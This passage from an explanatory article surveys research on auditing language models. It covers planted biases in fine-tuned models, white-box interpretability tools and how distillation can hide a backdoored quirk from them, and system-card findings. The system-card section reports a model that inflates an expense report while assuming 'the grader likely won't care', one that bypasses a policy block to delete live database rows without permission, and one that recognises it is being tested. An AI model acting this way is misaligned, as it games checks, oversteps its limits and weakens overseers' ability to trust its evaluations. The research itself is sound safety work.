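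The same team used medical exam questions to train a more realistic set of flaws into Llama 3.1 8B. One group of models recommends lower doses for Asian patients, another tends to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, and a third chooses aggressive treatment for young patients. The training data also included otherwise similar patients without the relevant trait, and the models learned to give the original answer for them.

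Activation differences on web text revealed almost nothing about these biases, even in models trained without any unrelated data. The contrasting patients may be the reason, since a model that always favoured low doses would get their questions wrong. Narrow fine-tuning therefore doesn't always leave readable traces. Mixing in chat data had no such traces to remove, and in all six comparisons it made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's, so Wang and colleagues advise against it unless there is another reason to do it.

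They recommend DPO instead, followed by a partial return to the original weights:

W = (1 − q)·W₀ + q·W₁

W₀ is the original weights, W₁ is the weights after training, and q sets how much of the training to keep. In one model with the age bias, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, while medical accuracy and reasoning style moved back towards those of the original model. The bias became too weak only at q = 0.6 and below.

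The team then had an AI auditor investigate 163 of the medical models, three times each. The auditor began with ten biased answers, so its task was mostly explanation. Its success without white-box tools depended heavily on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The share of biased answers in which the model openly used the patient's race, sex or age had a correlation of 0.79 with the auditor's success. (Nobody had trained these models to conceal anything, so a model trained to hide its objective would presumably fall at the difficult end of this range.)

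The white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, the Jacobian lens and honesty steering. All three helped with the race bias, which was also the easiest for auditors to identify. Steering lowered the average score for the age bias, the hardest to identify, by 0.21 on a five-point scale. These relationships are all correlations, so they don't show that preserving a model's abilities would by itself make its flaws easier or harder to find.

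### Behaviour that nobody planted

Another response to these problems is to study behaviour that nobody planted. The data-attribution study of OLMo 2 examined one such behaviour, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) examined thousands in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They ran models on real user prompts, had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out surprising behaviour, and had an agent edit the prompts to find what caused it.

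In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The model wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Renaming them didn't change what the code did, so the misleading names must have caused most of the errors.

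Experiments like this one provide a test with known answers. Another model, the predictor, reads a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. Half of the edits in the test changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and the other half by at most 15. If a white-box tool explains the behaviour, the predictor should be more accurate with the tool than without it.

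The interpretability tools did not measurably improve the predictions. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, could use a tool up to five times per question. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, the AUC changed by −0.005 with an activation oracle, −0.012 with a natural language autoencoder and −0.005 with a sparse autoencoder, and all three confidence intervals included zero. Allowing more tool calls made no difference, nor did replacing the predictor with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings, and all four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, so a lack of effort or goodwill is an unlikely explanation.

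The predictor used the tools' output, which sometimes helped but about as often misled it or left out the relevant information. The output nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. The natural language autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

Karvonen and colleagues use this to explain why the same tools do well in auditing games. A planted quirk often shows up as a concept that nothing in the conversation explains. If the activations at the start of a reply represent "gold" and nobody has mentioned gold, the auditor has found the secret word. In the randomNum case, however, the cause was two parameter names in the prompt, which would be represented in the activations of any model given that prompt.

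The result undermines the assumption that a tool that recovers planted secrets can also explain why a normal model did something odd. It doesn't show that these tools would miss a hidden objective that arose in ordinary training, because the cause of such an objective, like that of the secret word, would lie in the weights and not in the prompt.

The test also did not cover attribution, even though attribution tries to measure the link between a feature and a behaviour. It excluded tools that alter the prompt or the activations, because using them is too close to running the experiment. That rule would exclude occlusion. Attribution graphs and gradient scores might be allowed, and Karvonen and colleagues mention that finding the link may require access to the weights or circuits.

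The same study also casts some doubt on a defence that users of these tools often give, which is that the tools are a source of ideas to be checked in other ways. In four published cases, a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. The study tested whether two older Claude models could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated the prompts in its fine-tuning data but not the responses. Claude Opus 4.1 gave this as its first guess in 9 of 10 attempts. In every case, both models had the right cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

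### What system cards report

Developers already use some of these tools in audits before release and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete users' tasks. According to the company's interpretability analyses, the model represents these actions as transgressive while it carries them out. Its activations also sometimes indicate that it is being tested or graded when its text doesn't mention this.

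Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives more detail. An investigator based on Claude used a natural language autoencoder to look for mismatches between the model's activations and its visible reasoning. Two of its examples show what this can add:

- In an expense audit, the model noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so that adding both charges would count it twice. Its visible reasoning said that it would include both and note the overlap. The autoencoder's text at that point included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the inflated total without a note.
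- In another task, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database. The model used a workaround without asking for permission. Just before this, the autoencoder's text suggested that the user had already approved the deletion, which the user had not.

In both cases, a reader of the transcript could see what the model did wrong, and the autoencoder supplied a possible reason. The reason matters because a model that wrongly assumes it has approval needs a different remedy from one that ignores the lack of approval. But natural language autoencoders sometimes produce false claims, and Anthropic reports no experiment that checks either reason. One such experiment would be to steer the model against the idea of a grader and see whether the note about the receipt returns.

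In the white-box analysis of Claude Opus 5, the investigator worked on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of the model. This was very unlikely to reveal harmful behaviour that the monitoring had missed, and the analysis reports no such behaviour and no hidden objective. It did find unspoken considerations behind known misbehaviour, including frequent signs that the model treated its task as a graded test.

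Those signs affect how far one can trust the behavioural tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Claude Opus 5 before release, found that the model mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of runs of one evaluation. When the testers asked the model to compare pairs of transcripts, it could tell that evaluation from real use with 95% accuracy. The institute could not rule out that the model recognised the tests without saying so and behaved better as a result. Reading more of the model's output won't settle this, so white-box tools could be valuable, but for the same reason nobody can independently check their results. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about system cards, and note that developers present most such findings with caveats.

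### Why researchers still plant flaws

Despite these problems, model organisms remain the only test for hidden objectives that has a known answer. Experiments with edited prompts have known answers only for causes that someone can edit out of a prompt. A system card's finding about an unmentioned grader can be plausible and useful even if no one can check whether it is correct.

The artefacts also matter less for some threats, such as someone fine-tuning a backdoor into an open model and uploading it. That attacker is doing much the same as a researcher who builds a model organism, so the traces of narrow training could help to screen downloaded models. A careful attacker could remove many of these traces, though. In the small OLMo and Gemma models, distilling a quirk from a model fine-tuned by DPO hid it from activation oracles at least as well as including it in the original training did,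 and took far less compute.

The integrated and distilled models are probably the closest available substitutes for models with objectives that might arise by accident. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include both kinds, cover several training methods and report how strongly each model shows its behaviour. Wang and colleagues would add checks that the altered model's knowledge, conversation and reasoning are unchanged.
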